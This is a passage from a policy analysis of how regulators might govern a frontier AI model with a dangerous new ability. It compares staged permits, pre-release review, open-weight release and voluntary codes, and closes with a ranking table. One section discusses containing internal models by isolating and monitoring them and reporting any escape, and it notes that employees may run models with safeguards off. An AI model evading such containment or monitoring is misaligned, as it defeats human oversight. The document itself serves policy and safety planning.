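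By the third month, the regulator must decide whether to admit more users. Suppose the first group finds 1,000 serious flaws a month but repairs only 400. After three months, 1,800 known flaws remain open, and an attacker who stole the list could use them all. Admitting more users would make the list longer. The regulator should therefore open the next stage when repairs have caught up, and fund maintainers who cannot keep up. It should also decide in advance what would close a stage, such as a confirmed attack through an authorised account.

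At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the time horizon of the best models would grow about tenfold in a year, and the model that caused the alarm would no longer be exceptional. A permit tied to its name would then restrict an ordinary product but not its successors. The permit should instead apply to any model above a stated score on a private test, and testers should raise that score as defences improve. A formal standard begun in the first week on ISO's 18-month track would still be six months from publication at the end of that year.

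### The same model with open weights

If the developer plans to publish the weights, the regulator has to decide before release. It should judge the model without its safeguards, since users will be able to remove them. Review is the most useful tool, and a technical specification could help if several laboratories need to quickly test the model the same way. An emergency authorization can still give defenders early access, but only while the developer keeps the weights private.

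The developer could therefore run the model as a closed service for the first three months and publish the weights later if defenders have repaired enough. It could reverse this staged release at any point before publishing the weights, but not afterwards. After a year, a code or permit could still govern companies that offer the model as a service, but not people who run their own copies. If another developer had already published an equally capable model, delay would achieve much less.

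No single country can make this work alone, because a developer elsewhere could publish a similar model.

### A model that stays inside the company

If a developer uses a model only for its own research, there is no release for the regulator to act on. Conditional approval and most exemptions control access to a market, so they would not apply. The danger comes from the model's access to the internet and the company's systems, and from employees who run it with its safeguards off.

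The closest precedent is the NIH Guidelines for gene research, which required stronger laboratory containment for riskier experiments, whether or not anyone planned to sell a product. In the first week, a developer could follow a similar voluntary code by isolating the model, monitoring it and reporting any escape. By the third month, outside auditors could inspect the records. Anthropic's agreement with METR, for example, gives METR wide access to records and lets employees share confidential information, initially for eight weeks. After a year, the regulator could require a staged permit that started with isolated tests and allowed internet access only after monitoring of the model had worked.

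American states have begun to move towards regulating models before deployment. Development can trigger duties under an Illinois law, according to Huxiu, but the main disclosure duties in state laws still begin at deployment. Regulating models before then is difficult because outsiders may not know they exist. *Certified Safe* lists unauthorised internal use first among the challenges for approval regulation and recommends better protection for whistleblowers.

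### Ranking the tools

The table ranks the tools from 1 (best) to 8 (worst) for a closed frontier model with a dangerous new ability. In the last column, 1 means the tool needs the least legal authority. The speed ranks assume any necessary law is already in place.

The ranks are judgements based on how the tools worked for drones, medicines and vehicles, and another reader of the same evidence could reasonably move several of them by a place or two. Adding up the ranks would be misleading. For example, a voluntary code needs little legal authority, but a reckless developer can ignore it for the same reason. A government that could create only one new power should probably choose the power to hold a model for review and then widen access in stages, with early access for defenders.

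| Tool | Speed | Evidence gained | Reversibility | Legal authority needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release review | 2: takes weeks | 3: officials test the model directly, but only before use | 1: the public does not have the model yet | 3: can be voluntary, but needs a law to block release |
| Emergency authorization | 1: can begin within days | 4: defenders' reports, if somebody checks that they arrive | 3: few users to cut off, but they keep what they found | 6: a ban on release and a power to declare an emergency |
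| Staged permit | 6: each stage takes time | 1: the next stage depends on results from the last | 2: the regulator can return to an earlier stage | 7: a licensing law that covers every stage |
| Voluntary code | 3: promises take weeks, detailed rules months | 5: company reports, with some outside checks | 6: experts can revise the code, but not undo a release | 2: none to sign, some to enforce |
| Technical specification | 7: drafting and voting take months | 7: comparable tests, but no duty to share results | 5: easy to withdraw, though companies may have built on it | 1: none |
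| Exemption | 5: officials decide case by case | 6: covers only the uses they allow | 4: they can revoke it for one holder | 5: a ban and a power to waive it |
| Conditional approval | 8: needs substantial evidence first | 2: a required study, often late | 7: many users, and withdrawal can take years | 8: powers to license, order studies and withdraw approval |
| Postponed duty | 4: days for lenient enforcement, months for a new law | 8: none, unless legislators add a duty to report | 8: nobody can undo harm during the delay | 4: a power to change or not enforce an existing duty |
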